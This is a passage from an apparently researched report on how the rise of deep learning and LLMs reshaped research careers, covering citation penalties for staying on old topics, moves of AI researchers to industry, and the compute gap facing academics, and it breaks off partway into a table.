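Citations may be part of the reason. Jurgens matched each language paper at a machine learning conference with the three most similar \*ACL papers from the same year. The papers at machine learning conferences had about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same person, those at machine learning conferences had about 118% more.

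Given the second comparison, famous authors alone probably do not explain the gap. But people may send their best work to the machine learning conferences, and matching papers by title and abstract cannot control for their quality. Jurgens does not claim that moving a paper would increase its citations. A student could still reasonably act on the pattern, because hiring committees see the citations but not the reasons for them.

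### How many people left?

Jurgens's selection of researchers gives the closest thing to a count of people who left the field. Of the 5,403 people who met his conditions for 2015–2020, 1,222 (about 23%) had no language paper in his collection from 2021 to 2026. He excluded them, leaving 4,181.

Some people would have left anyway, so this isn't the rate at which LLMs drove people out. Measuring the effect of LLMs requires a normal rate for comparison, such as the share of people meeting the same conditions in 2010–2014 who published nothing on language in 2015–2020. If that share were 20%, LLMs could explain only about three of the 23 points. His collection goes back to 2010, so the comparison is feasible, but the study doesn't include it.

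ChatGPT also cannot be why the 1,222 stopped, because they had all published their last language paper in the collection by the end of 2020, almost two years before its release. It may have discouraged some of them from coming back. The figure counts someone who published a paper in 2021 and gave up in 2023 as active, so it leaves out the people ChatGPT is most likely to have displaced.

As with other counts of exits, some of the 1,222 may have changed field or done unpublished work for a company. The databases may also have failed to link a few people's earlier papers to their later ones.

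## Who changed direction, who did not, and how did each fare?

Machine learning researchers who stayed close to their earlier work after 2012 published more papers than those who moved away, but their papers tended to get slightly fewer citations. Bao and colleagues found this by following their 5,359 researchers from 2003 to 2022. Jurgens's figures on language researchers show where people published, while Bao's study also measures how much each person's work changed and how well it did afterwards.

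The study covers ICML and NeurIPS, two general machine learning conferences, so it includes specialists in speech, vision or language only if they also published there. Much of the older work at these conferences was on statistical approaches such as kernel methods, which include support vector machines, so few people in the study would have spent their time designing features like HOG.

### How the persistence score works

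The score relies on SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. It turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and papers on similar subjects get similar lists.

Suppose a researcher had 12 papers at the two conferences by the end of 2013 and published two more in 2014. A program picks two of the 12 at random and measures how similar they are to the two new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the average score is the researcher's persistence for 2014. The program compares equal numbers of papers because a small set of texts tends to look unlike a much larger one, whatever the subject.

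The average score is about 41. The scores are useful only for comparing years or people, so this doesn't mean that 41% of a typical researcher's work stayed the same.

### Comparing researchers with themselves

Bao and colleagues measured productivity as the number of papers a researcher published at the two conferences in a year. They measured impact as the average citation rank of those papers among all papers at the same conference that year, so a score of 60 means the papers had, on average, more citations than 60% of the others.

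Simply comparing researchers who rarely change topic with those who often do would be misleading. Suppose Ana rarely changes topic and her papers usually rank around 80, where higher is better, while Ben often changes topic and his usually rank around 40. Staying on one topic would seem to help a lot, even if Ana's papers did well only because she was better known.

The study therefore compares each person with themselves, using a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. If Ana's papers rank 82 in a year when her persistence is 30, and 78 in a year when it is 50, then 20 more points of persistence go with 4 fewer points of impact, or 0.2 points of impact per point of persistence. The regression combines these comparisons from everyone. Statisticians call the adjustment for stable differences between people an author fixed effect. A similar adjustment for each year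 removes anything that affected everyone at once.

The regression also controls for the researcher's results in the previous year, the number of co-authors, how well cited those co-authors were, and how often they had worked with the researcher before. It can't control for unrecorded changes in a researcher's circumstances, such as a new job that brings both a new topic and better students.

The main impact regression includes only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, about half. It leaves out those who published in only one year, since their work can't be compared across years.

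### More papers, slightly fewer citations for each

Before 2013, persistence made no measurable difference to impact. From 2013, ten more points of persistence were associated with 1.77 percentile points less impact, or about 18 places lower at a conference with 1,000 papers. Bao and colleagues call this the rigidity penalty. With the margin of error, the penalty is between about 0.8 and 2.8 percentile points.

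Ten more points of persistence was also associated with about 0.28 more papers a year after 2013. The figure before 2013 was about 0.23, so persistent researchers were already publishing more. With deep learning, they came to be cited less.

The next table covers author-years after 2012. An author-year is one researcher in one year with at least one paper at the conferences. The last column gives the share of author-years in each band that ranked in the top tenth of the whole group for impact.

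| Persistence score | Share of author-years | Share of papers | Chance of a top-tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 25–50 | 59.7% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
| 50–75 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| 75–100 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

Researchers in the highest band published about four times as many papers as average but almost never had a year in the top tenth for impact. This is partly because impact is averaged over the year's papers. Someone with one paper can easily get a very high score, while someone with ten needs nearly all of them to do well.

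The link between persistence and output may also come partly from how the score is calculated. If the program pools the papers on each side before comparing them, as its description suggests, a year with one paper can score low because that paper was unusual for its author. In a year with eight papers, the unusual ones tend to average out, which raises the score. When Bao and colleagues used a different score based on 30 broad topics, the link with output remained but was about a third as strong as with a version of their original score.

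They also multiplied each person's number of papers by their impact to get a rough total. By this measure, people did steadily better the closer they stayed to their earlier work. A committee that counts papers would therefore disagree with one that looks for a single outstanding paper about who had coped well.

Most researchers ended up in between, with almost 60% of author-years in the 25 to 50 band, although none of the outcomes is at its best there. Bao and colleagues suggest that many people wanted both papers and citations and settled for some of each. Others may have wanted to move further but lacked the time to retrain. Funding could also have held them back, since grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals, while conferences can change what they favor within a few years. Switching to neural networks in 2014 might have helped a researcher get into NeurIPS but made it harder to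 win a grant.

### Who stayed closest to earlier work

Researchers who published more tended to stay closer to their old lines of work. Each extra paper in one year went with a persistence score about 3.2 points higher in the next. Citations mattered much less, with ten more percentile points of impact going with a score only 0.15 points higher. The most prolific researchers also had the most output to lose by changing direction.

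Researchers who had many co-authors, or who had often worked with the same ones, also changed less, and papers by long-standing teams tended to have less impact. The teams that still published at the conferences just after 2013 were more experienced than usual, but over the next few years they took on more new co-authors and then kept working with them. Zisserman's work with Simonyan at Oxford may fit this pattern.

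Age was a poor predictor of who adapted. Older researchers in this group published slightly more than younger ones and had almost the same impact. Bao and colleagues cite research on an earlier scientific change, which found that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, faster than junior ones.

Some people had high persistence scores because they had been working on neural networks all along. Only 65 members of the group submitted papers to the first ICLR conference in 2013, but they accounted for 65.7% of its submissions and 77.3% of its accepted papers. Researchers whose earlier work was already fairly close to deep learning had less need to change. After 2013 they had slightly higher persistence scores than those whose work was further away, and published more papers per active year (1.65 compared with 1.50). The regression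 cannot separate them from people who kept using the older methods, so the penalty for the latter may be larger than the average suggests.

### How solid is the citation penalty?

Bao and colleagues estimated the penalty separately for each year and found that it was close to zero from 2013 to 2015. It then grew unevenly, reaching 2.76 percentile points for every ten points of persistence in 2022. The yearly estimates are rough, and only the one for 2022 is clearly different from zero on its own. Still, the pattern suggests that a machine learning researcher could have waited two or three years after AlexNet without losing many citations. Groups that competed on ImageNet had less time, because their method fell far behind in a single contest.

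Part of the penalty could reflect unpopular topics. Someone who kept writing about kernel methods would have lost citations as the field's interest faded, even if their papers were as good as before. To test this, the team sorted papers into 30 topics and ranked each against others on the same topic from the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth, so persistent researchers were still cited less than others working on the same topics, though 30 topics is a coarse division for a whole field. The team can't tell whether the remaining penalty reflects weaker papers or the changing preferences of reviewers and readers.

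A second test compared researchers with each other. The team split those who published after 2013 into a more persistent half and a less persistent half, and paired each person in one half with someone in the other who had been similar before 2013 on seven characteristics, including productivity, impact, academic age and how close their work already was to deep learning. This produced 926 pairs.

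On average, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range, calculated from the reported significance level, runs from nearly three points lower to about one point higher.

Bao and colleagues think the matched comparison was too weak to detect the penalty because it gives each person a single label for a whole decade, while the main model uses changes from year to year. That is plausible, but the two methods also measure different things. In the main model, a researcher's papers did somewhat worse in the years when that person stayed closer to earlier work. It doesn't follow that people who stayed close throughout the decade had noticeably less impact than similar people who moved, and the matched comparison gives little evidence that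 they did.

The model is also of little use for predicting how any individual will fare. It explains about 3% of the variation in impact, and persistence alone explains 0.4%. A researcher deciding whether to switch in 2014 could have predicted very little about the next paper's success from the size of the move.

The team also tested whether persistence in one year predicted impact two years later and found no clear relationship. The test included only people who had published in three consecutive years, which removed about two-thirds of the data, so this finding isn't strong evidence either way.

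### How many people disappeared after 2012?

Nobody could join the group after 2012, so the number of its members publishing at ICML and NeurIPS would probably have fallen even without deep learning. A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the drop from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013.

Of the 5,359 members, 688 were already there in 2003, and the other 4,671 first appeared over the next nine years, an average of 519 a year. If 2012 had an average number of newcomers, about 879 of that year's 1,398 authors had published there before. The number of returning authors would then have fallen by about 10%, to 791 in 2013. But 2012 was an unusually busy year and may well have had more newcomers than average. If it had 607 or more, the number of returning authors did not fall.

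By the same kind of count, the group had 9,353 author-years in the ten years to 2012 and 7,524 in the ten years after, about 20% fewer. The way the group was chosen made some decline inevitable.

The dip from 772 authors in 2014 to 588 in 2015 is harder to explain by selection alone, since the rules did not change that year. Submissions to ICLR may have contributed a little, but ICLR published only 6.8% of the group's papers between 2013 and 2017. The conferences later grew and had room for many more papers, which may explain some of the recovery.

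The matched comparison used 1,852 of the 5,359 researchers, all of whom published at the two conferences again after 2012. At least 35% therefore returned, and up to 65% may never have. The study doesn't include the same count for an earlier group, such as people who published between 1993 and 2002, so we can't tell how unusual this is.

The researchers who left had mostly been less productive, but they were only a little more junior than those who stayed. By 2012 they had been publishing for an average of 13.3 years, compared with 15.1.

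People who left also affect the estimated citation penalty, because the main model includes people only in years when they published. The penalty grew slightly when Bao and colleagues assumed that those who left would have kept their previous level of impact, and disappeared when they assigned them all an impact of zero. The team considers the second assumption unrealistic, since people who leave a conference may still do influential work elsewhere. Still, the estimate depends partly on what happened to people the data doesn't track.

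### Why a much larger study found the opposite

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 25.8 million papers from across the sciences in *The pivot penalty in research*. They measured how far each paper pivoted by how much the journals it cited differed from those the author had cited before. Among papers that stayed closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest. This pivot penalty held even for research on COVID-19, where scientists had a strong reason to change subject.

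Bao and colleagues found that moving away from earlier work was associated with more citations, while Hill and colleagues found the opposite. Several differences between the studies help explain the disagreement.

Hill's and Bao's studies measured different kinds of change. A researcher who replaced kernel methods with neural networks could go on citing papers from NeurIPS and ICML, so the pivot might be small by Hill's measure. The same researcher's persistence in Bao's study would fall, because the titles and abstracts of their papers had changed. The biggest pivots in Hill's data are more like a physicist starting to write about epidemics. Someone who moved that far would usually stop publishing at machine learning conferences and drop out of Bao's data.

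Where researchers moved also mattered. After 2012 the whole of machine learning was moving towards neural networks, so those who changed direction were usually following their audience. By contrast, most pivots in a collection of 25.8 million papers take the author away from an audience that already knows them. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) note in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that Hill's team found support for the explanation that expertise, reputation and professional contacts are tied to the old community.

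Failed moves are also less visible in Bao's study. If someone tried neural networks in 2014 and had every paper rejected, that year has no impact score, and the failure shows up only as lower output. Researchers who moved did publish less, so changing direction had a downside that the citations don't show.

The paradigm change can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bao's data show no citation penalty before 2013 for moving away from earlier work. If Hill's pattern applied to every change of direction in normal times, it should have appeared at ICML and NeurIPS in those years too. It was probably absent because changes of direction within two conferences are small.

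An anonymous referee criticized Hill's method in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version. The referee praised the study's broad scope and strong data but thought the team had not looked enough at the benefits of pivoting. The referee also suggested that the rewards might arrive later or that journals' preferences might have changed, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

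### How often people switch, and how far they go

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied how often scientists changed topic, using the publication records of 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in American Physical Society journals. They linked any two of a physicist's papers that shared a reference and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. Most physicists had three or four main topics.

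The team counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers were on different topics. With two topics, A and B, a career of A, A, A, B, B, B contains one switch in five steps, while A, B, A, B, A, B contains five. Physicists who started their careers more recently worked on about as many topics as earlier ones but switched between them more often.

The most productive tenth of physicists switched topics less than average during the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average throughout their careers.

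Researchers in Bao's study who switched published less. Zeng's results might lead one to expect the opposite, because the researchers in Bao's study had on average been publishing for over a decade when deep learning took over. One reason for the difference may be that Zeng counts going back to an old topic as a switch, whereas Bao compares new work with everything the person had done at the two conferences. Someone alternating between familiar topics would have a high switching rate in Zeng's study but show little change in Bao's. Zeng's physicists had also all published at least 50 papers, which excludes anyone whose output fell sharply after a change.

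Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found that scientists with more past success are less likely to enter a new area. When they compared physicists whose earlier papers had done equally well, the link between switching and later citations almost disappeared, so the lower switching rate of highly cited physicists doesn't mean that switching reduces citations.

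Yang and colleagues then measured separately how often researchers switched topics and how far they moved. They called a paper exploratory if it covered at least one area missing from the author's previous five papers, so someone with four such papers out of ten had a frequency of 40%. The distance depended on how closely related the new topics were to the old ones. They give acoustics to lasers as an example of a long move and statistics to machine learning as a much shorter one.

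With past performance and several other factors taken into account, scientists who switched topics often had more citations later, and those who moved to more distant topics had fewer. The most successful group, only about 14% of the physicists, switched often but to nearby topics. Their later papers averaged about 10% more citations than everyone else's, and up to 19% more than those of scientists who switched rarely but moved far. The team found the same pattern in biomedicine and chemistry.

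Scientists who changed abruptly to frequent, short moves also did better afterwards. This makes it more likely that the pattern itself helps, but nobody assigned them to change, so something else may have caused both the change and the success.

These results fit the machine learning evidence quite well. Yang's successful scientists made short moves, similar to using a neural network on a familiar problem for a familiar audience. Hill's largest pivots are long moves. Yang's data don't include computer science, so this is a comparison between fields, not a direct test.

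### Switching costs for students and outside computer science

Changing field puts people at a disadvantage even before they have a reputation to lose. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. After accounting for grades and other characteristics, they found that an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a typical acceptance rate of 15%.

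Students who changed subject and were admitted also took longer to graduate. They published about as much as the others and were cited about as often, with no sign that they were more likely to produce exceptional work. Lack of training in the new subject may therefore explain some of the penalty that established researchers face when they change direction.

A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field seemed to reduce the disadvantage in admissions by about three-quarters. This result was not statistically significant with the team's main measure of distance, but it was with two others. Established machine learning teams similarly brought in new co-authors as they changed direction.

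Scientists outside computer science seem to have had a different experience, because AI gave them an extra tool without making their subject obsolete. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues, published in January 2026, that covered 41 million papers. Scientists whose papers the team flagged as involving AI published more than three times as many articles as those who did not use it, and their careers advanced faster. By contrast, machine learning researchers who moved towards deep learning published less than those who did not.

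The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the extra papers, because scientists who were already productive or well funded may have adopted it first. Evans's team also found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas, so the gains for individual scientists may not have benefited science as a whole.

### Did the change make room for newcomers?

Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that outsiders move into a field after one of its star scientists dies. Bao and colleagues think a paradigm change can have a similar effect while the stars are still alive. Established researchers stay, but their expertise loses value, and people with less invested in the old methods can overtake them.

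Their data support only part of this. Less prolific researchers did move further from their earlier work, and those who moved tended to get more citations per paper after 2013. But everyone in the study had published at the conferences before deep learning took over, so the study compares insiders only with each other. The researchers who had published most also continued to publish more than the others, so it is hard to say that they lost their place.

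The study checked for an influx of newcomers only at ICML and NeurIPS, and found little sign of one. In the first few years after 2013, the share of authors at these conferences who had never published there before was not significantly higher than in the years before or after.

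## Who moved to industry, and how wide is the academic compute gap?

Between 2001 and 2019, the share of AI researchers in the United States who worked in industry rose from 48% to 68%. Those who stayed in universities often have very little computing power, which leaves a compute gap between them and company researchers. In a 2024 survey, the typical academic could use four graphics processors (GPUs) for days at a time.

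Professors' moves to industry and universities' lack of computing power are separate problems, though people who worry about an academic "brain drain" often treat them as one. A professor may join a company for the salary alone, and a university could keep every professor and still be unable to train a large model.

### How many people moved

The 68% figure comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked researchers' publications to US Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) inferred employers from the affiliations printed on papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched conference authors with their online professional profiles. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman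 and Jin, 2022) counted only professors. The figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* come from a yearly survey of new PhDs.

| Study | People | Years | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Jin | AI professors | 2004–2018 | 211 left, fully or in part: 149 for industry jobs, 62 to found start-ups |
| Jurowetzki and colleagues | 60,701 authors of AI papers | 2000–2020 | 8% moved from academia to industry |
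| Akcigit and colleagues | 42,000 AI researchers in the US | 2001–2021 | Share in industry rose from 48% to 68% by 2019 |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | 150,000 computer science researchers | 2000–2023 | Share of PhD graduates in academia after three years fell from 61% (2005) to 47% (2020) |
| Stanford HAI | New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2010–2024 | Share going into industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024 |

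The 8% and the 68% are compatible because they measure different things. Akcigit and colleagues count where everyone worked, including people who joined a company straight from a degree. Jurowetzki and colleagues count only people who published from a university first and from a company later. Anyone who stopped publishing when they joined a company disappears from their data, so 8% is probably too low.

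Few academics leave for industry in any one year. Akcigit and colleagues put the yearly rate at 2.2% around 2010 and 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from about 4.4% to 6.6%. Gofman and Jin counted 211 professors who left, or about 14 a year.

Much of the alarm came from the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took industry jobs. It rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described industry's growing lead, and MIT Sloan quoted Thompson as saying that academics were getting priced out.

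That trend has since reversed. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. The rise weakens the claim that universities can no longer recruit, but the survey only records where people go after graduating. Some of the 145 may leave within a few years, as young academics increasingly did in the decade before.

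### Whom the companies hired

Companies mostly hired people who already knew deep learning. They don't seem to have taken in many experts whose methods had lost their value.

Jurowetzki and colleagues estimated that, in a given year, an academic who had published a deep learning paper was about 76% more likely to move to industry than a similar academic who had not. The difference fell to about 19% once they also accounted for citations, output and co-authors, so deep learning researchers were attractive to industry partly because they were highly cited. People who later moved had averaged 4.2 citations per paper, compared with 1.3 for those who stayed in academia. Those who moved also tended to do so early in their careers.

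The difference was much larger for researchers who were both early in their careers and highly cited. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* reports an estimate, based on nearly seven million papers, that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether having a paper accepted at ICLR, a deep learning conference, itself helped researchers get jobs. ICLR publishes rejected papers and referees' scores, so the team could compare accepted and rejected authors with similar scores and job histories. The study covered 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.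 The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, acceptance made only men more likely to move to these firms, while it made women more likely to get a tenure-track university post.

This design is more convincing than a simple comparison because papers just above and just below the line are often about equally good. But the study covers a period when deep learning was already dominant, so it can't show whom companies hired in 2013.

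Companies probably did not hire most of the people who dropped out of ICML and NeurIPS after 2012. The leavers in Bao and colleagues' study were mostly less productive and less cited, and recruiters wanted nearly the opposite. Akcigit and colleagues found that among researchers who left universities, those over 45 were much less likely than younger ones to join the information sector and more often went into health care.

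None of these studies records which methods a person used before deep learning, so nobody has counted how many experts in the older methods moved to industry. Linking Bao and colleagues' persistence scores to the Census records would give a better answer.

Companies did help some specialists who already worked for them, such as the speech researchers Li Deng at Microsoft and Brian Kingsbury at IBM.

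### What happened after they moved

Those who moved earned much more. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia with similar people who changed jobs within it, so that everyone compared had been willing to move. After three years, the earnings of those who left had risen by 63% relative to those who stayed. The gap is far wider at the very top. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the figure for academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. By 2025, some new PhDs were getting offers in the high six or even seven figures (Sternlicht, 2025, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*).

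In the same comparison, people who went to industry also wrote 65% fewer papers a year. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, since their chance of having any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six large firms with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, the first group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the second's, with AI papers down 46% and papers in other areas of computer science down 65%. The team estimates that, as a result, about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 others are missing from the public record each year. Both numbers are rough. Some people may have published unusually many papers just before moving in order to get hired, which would exaggerate the later fall. The team also notes that the estimates could be too low, since the people who moved might otherwise have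 gone on to publish even more.

Studies disagree about how moving to industry affected the quality of the papers researchers went on to publish. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that people who moved gained about 8 percentile points in citation rank and then lost about 0.7 a year relative to matched academics, so the gain disappeared after roughly ten years. A later study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that novelty and impact tended to fall after a move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the large firms produced more highly cited AI papers, and fewer in other areas. The studies define impact and the comparison group differently, which may explain the disagreement.

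People may have published fewer papers because their research was secret, because they were building products or because they had no reason to publish. The increase in patents suggests that at least some of their work was new. Companies can also discourage particular papers. As an example, Jurowetzki and colleagues say that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru in December 2020 after she and senior managers disagreed over a paper she had written with Emily Bender.

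**Returns and layoffs.** Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left academia were still in industry within five years. Jurowetzki and colleagues found a smaller but steady flow from companies to universities, and suggest that some people may have disliked the corporate environment. These studies don't count layoffs, and their career data mostly end before ChatGPT. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI units, including some at its research laboratory, FAIR.

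### What the departures did to students

The departures also left the professors' students worse off. Gofman and Jin studied 504 people who founded AI start-ups after graduating from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018, and compared universities that had lost many tenured AI professors with those that had lost few.

A one-standard-deviation increase in professor departures, roughly the difference between an average university and one with fairly heavy losses, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among later graduates. Those who did found companies raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding. The effect was stronger when the departing professors specialised in deep learning or came from a leading department.

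Only departures four to six years before graduation mattered, which is before most students enrolled. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, presumably because those students had already taken the professor's courses. Gofman and Jin therefore think that the students missed out on specialised knowledge. They found no sign that the best PhD students had chosen other universities, and start-ups outside AI were unaffected.

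The result suggests that deep learning was hard to learn from online courses and free software alone. But start-ups are an odd measure of what students have learned, and most graduates never start one.

### How much computing power academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about the compute they could use for themselves or for a single project, since a large university cluster is of little help to someone who gets only a small share of it. Most respondents were PhD students. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and spread by word of mouth, Twitter and university chat groups, so the sample is not random.

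Between 70% and 80% of respondents used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones. Only 17% reported pre-training a model, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Most respondents relied on machines their institution owned, because buying was usually cheaper than renting. The most popular GPUs included a $1,300 desktop card and a $4,800 workstation card.

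Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that, as the compute gap widened, academic-only teams became less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on foundation models. These are large general models that others adapt to particular tasks. The paper also notes that academic groups may lack engineers who specialise in the hardware, so extra GPUs alone might not close the gap.

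There is also a gap between universities. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after 2012, large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while other universities fell behind. They attribute the divergence to computing power, partly based on an analysis of the papers' text.

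### How long would a training run take?

RoBERTa, a language model with about 350 million parameters, is small by present standards. *$100K or 100 Days* estimates that training it would take 1,070 days on one GPU of the slowest type considered, 266 days on four and 170 days on eight. Eight GPUs need well over an eighth of the time that one needs (134 days) because GPUs that share a job lose time exchanging results. With a much faster type, the estimates are 394 days for one GPU, 100 for four and 50 for eight. Someone who has four GPUs of either type for a few days at a time can't finish the training.

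GPT-3 is a much larger example. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

The $4,800 workstation card can do up to 150 trillion operations a second, so four of them can do 6 × 10¹⁴. Dividing the total by this speed gives

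3.15 × 10²³ / (6 × 10¹⁴) = 5.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 17 years.

In practice, GPUs run well below their top speed during training. Assuming they reach 40% of it, the run would take about 42 years. It would also need complicated workarounds, because the parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the four cards have 192 gigabytes of memory in total.

If a university instead bought 256 of these cards, for about $1.2 million, and gave them all to one project, training would take about 237 days at the same 40%. A rich department could therefore just about reproduce a model from 2020, if it could reserve the machines for eight months and the first training run succeeded.

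Companies have greatly expanded their computing since then. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025. As of February 2026, they were expected to spend $650 billion that year. According to Stanford HAI, AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. Much of that capacity serves customers, so these totals overstate what a company researcher can use for an experiment.

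Public programmes try to narrow the gap by giving academics shared machines. In the United States, a task force proposed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would offer researchers a public computing cloud and public data sets. Canada has had a national computing platform for longer, but by the early 2020s academics there were requesting 25 times as much GPU time as in 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of the demand. The total size of a public machine is therefore a poor measure of the gap. A better measure is how many GPUs one project can get and for how long, which the 2024 survey covered.

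### Did the compute gap cause the departures?

Access to data and computing probably explains part of the move to industry, but the studies can't separate its effect from that of pay. Jurowetzki and colleagues expected this access to draw deep learning researchers into companies, and those researchers did move at a higher rate. But the team had no salary data, and companies were also offering these researchers the most money.

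After the transformer appeared in 2017, the yearly rate at which young academics moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to smaller or newer firms stayed flat. This timing also suggests that academics moved to get the data and computing that improve transformers, but large firms could also pay more.

### Did industry save careers or narrow research?

On the favourable reading, companies gave researchers good jobs and equipment when universities could offer neither. The people who moved did well financially, and most stayed. Their work also continued to reach other researchers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) notes that papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as those without. Companies also gave academics free tools, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, which many of them use to build neural networks.

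Critics reply that companies choose problems for commercial reasons and keep more of the results to themselves. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that a few firms could control the most advanced models, with less competition even in research. Sanders and Schneier worry about losing curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of the companies' products.

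The strongest evidence that research narrowed is that researchers' output of papers outside AI fell most when they joined large firms, and that academic teams became scarcer in the work that needs the most computing. The evidence is weaker for the field as a whole. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over two decades, even as its share of the researchers reached 68%. Academics still wrote most of the published research, with far less computing power.

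## What did academics without large compute turn to?

Academics who had only a few GPUs looked for work that needed ideas, data or expertise more than computing power. Some reduced the computing power needed to train neural networks. Others worked on languages with little text, tested models, studied how open models work or applied AI in other sciences. Companies later adopted some of their results, but sometimes a company's next LLM solved a problem before a PhD student could have finished a thesis on it.

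### The advice after ChatGPT

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) listed thirteen options for academics who could not keep up with companies, and gave drawbacks for most of them. Togelius and Yannakakis, both tenured professors who study AI for video games, wrote mainly for junior colleagues. The options ranged from giving up on influential work to joining a company, and included working on toy problems or small models, reusing and analyzing models that companies had released, and studying subjects that industry ignored.

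These academics were pessimistic about competing on scale. Training OpenAI's agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft took 720 GPUs nine days and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A university group would also have to pay for the failed attempts that came first. Career pressures discourage large projects too, because a PhD student needs several first-author papers to get a job, and a large project can occupy a whole team for years and produce one paper with one first author.

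*Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists research questions for new PhD students. Members of a University of Michigan laboratory wrote down ideas, grouped them, and kept topics that could support a thesis, did not depend on a paid service and fitted an academic budget. The list has 45 research directions in 14 areas, including sign language, how children learn to speak, and multi-step reasoning.

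Saphra and colleagues thought that small groups could also keep working on problems that LLMs handled well, because gaps in scale had closed before. For years after Google's n-gram models appeared in 2005, commercial systems led in translating into English. Then in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won that part of the yearly translation contest, thanks to KenLM, a program that let researchers build and use large n-gram models with far less computing power. Similarly, many small laboratories lacked the computing power to work with BERT when it came out, but within a few years it ran on a laptop.

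The n-gram precedent offers academics limited comfort. They needed eight years to catch up, and about three years later neural networks replaced the method. The rates of growth are also different now. Saphra and colleagues note that the computing used for LLMs has been doubling in less than a year, while hardware power has historically doubled every two years. Over eight years, hardware would improve 16-fold and a need that doubled every year would grow 256-fold, widening the gap 16-fold. A university can therefore expect to catch up with any particular old model, but not with the newest ones unless companies slow down. Saphra and colleagues themselves say that history doesn't always repeat itself.

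### Cheap experiments that large models adopted

Some techniques used in today's large models came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 techniques used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them. He estimated that the original experiments for about half of the techniques could have been run on eight H100s, a type of data-centre GPU.

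The table converts four of his estimates into time on four of the $4,800 workstation cards that academics often use, assuming the cards run at 40% of their top speed, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in total. At that speed, the estimate for byte-pair encoding becomes 9 × 10¹⁸ / (2.4 × 10¹⁴) = 37,500 seconds.

| Technique | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on four cards |
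|---|---|---|---|
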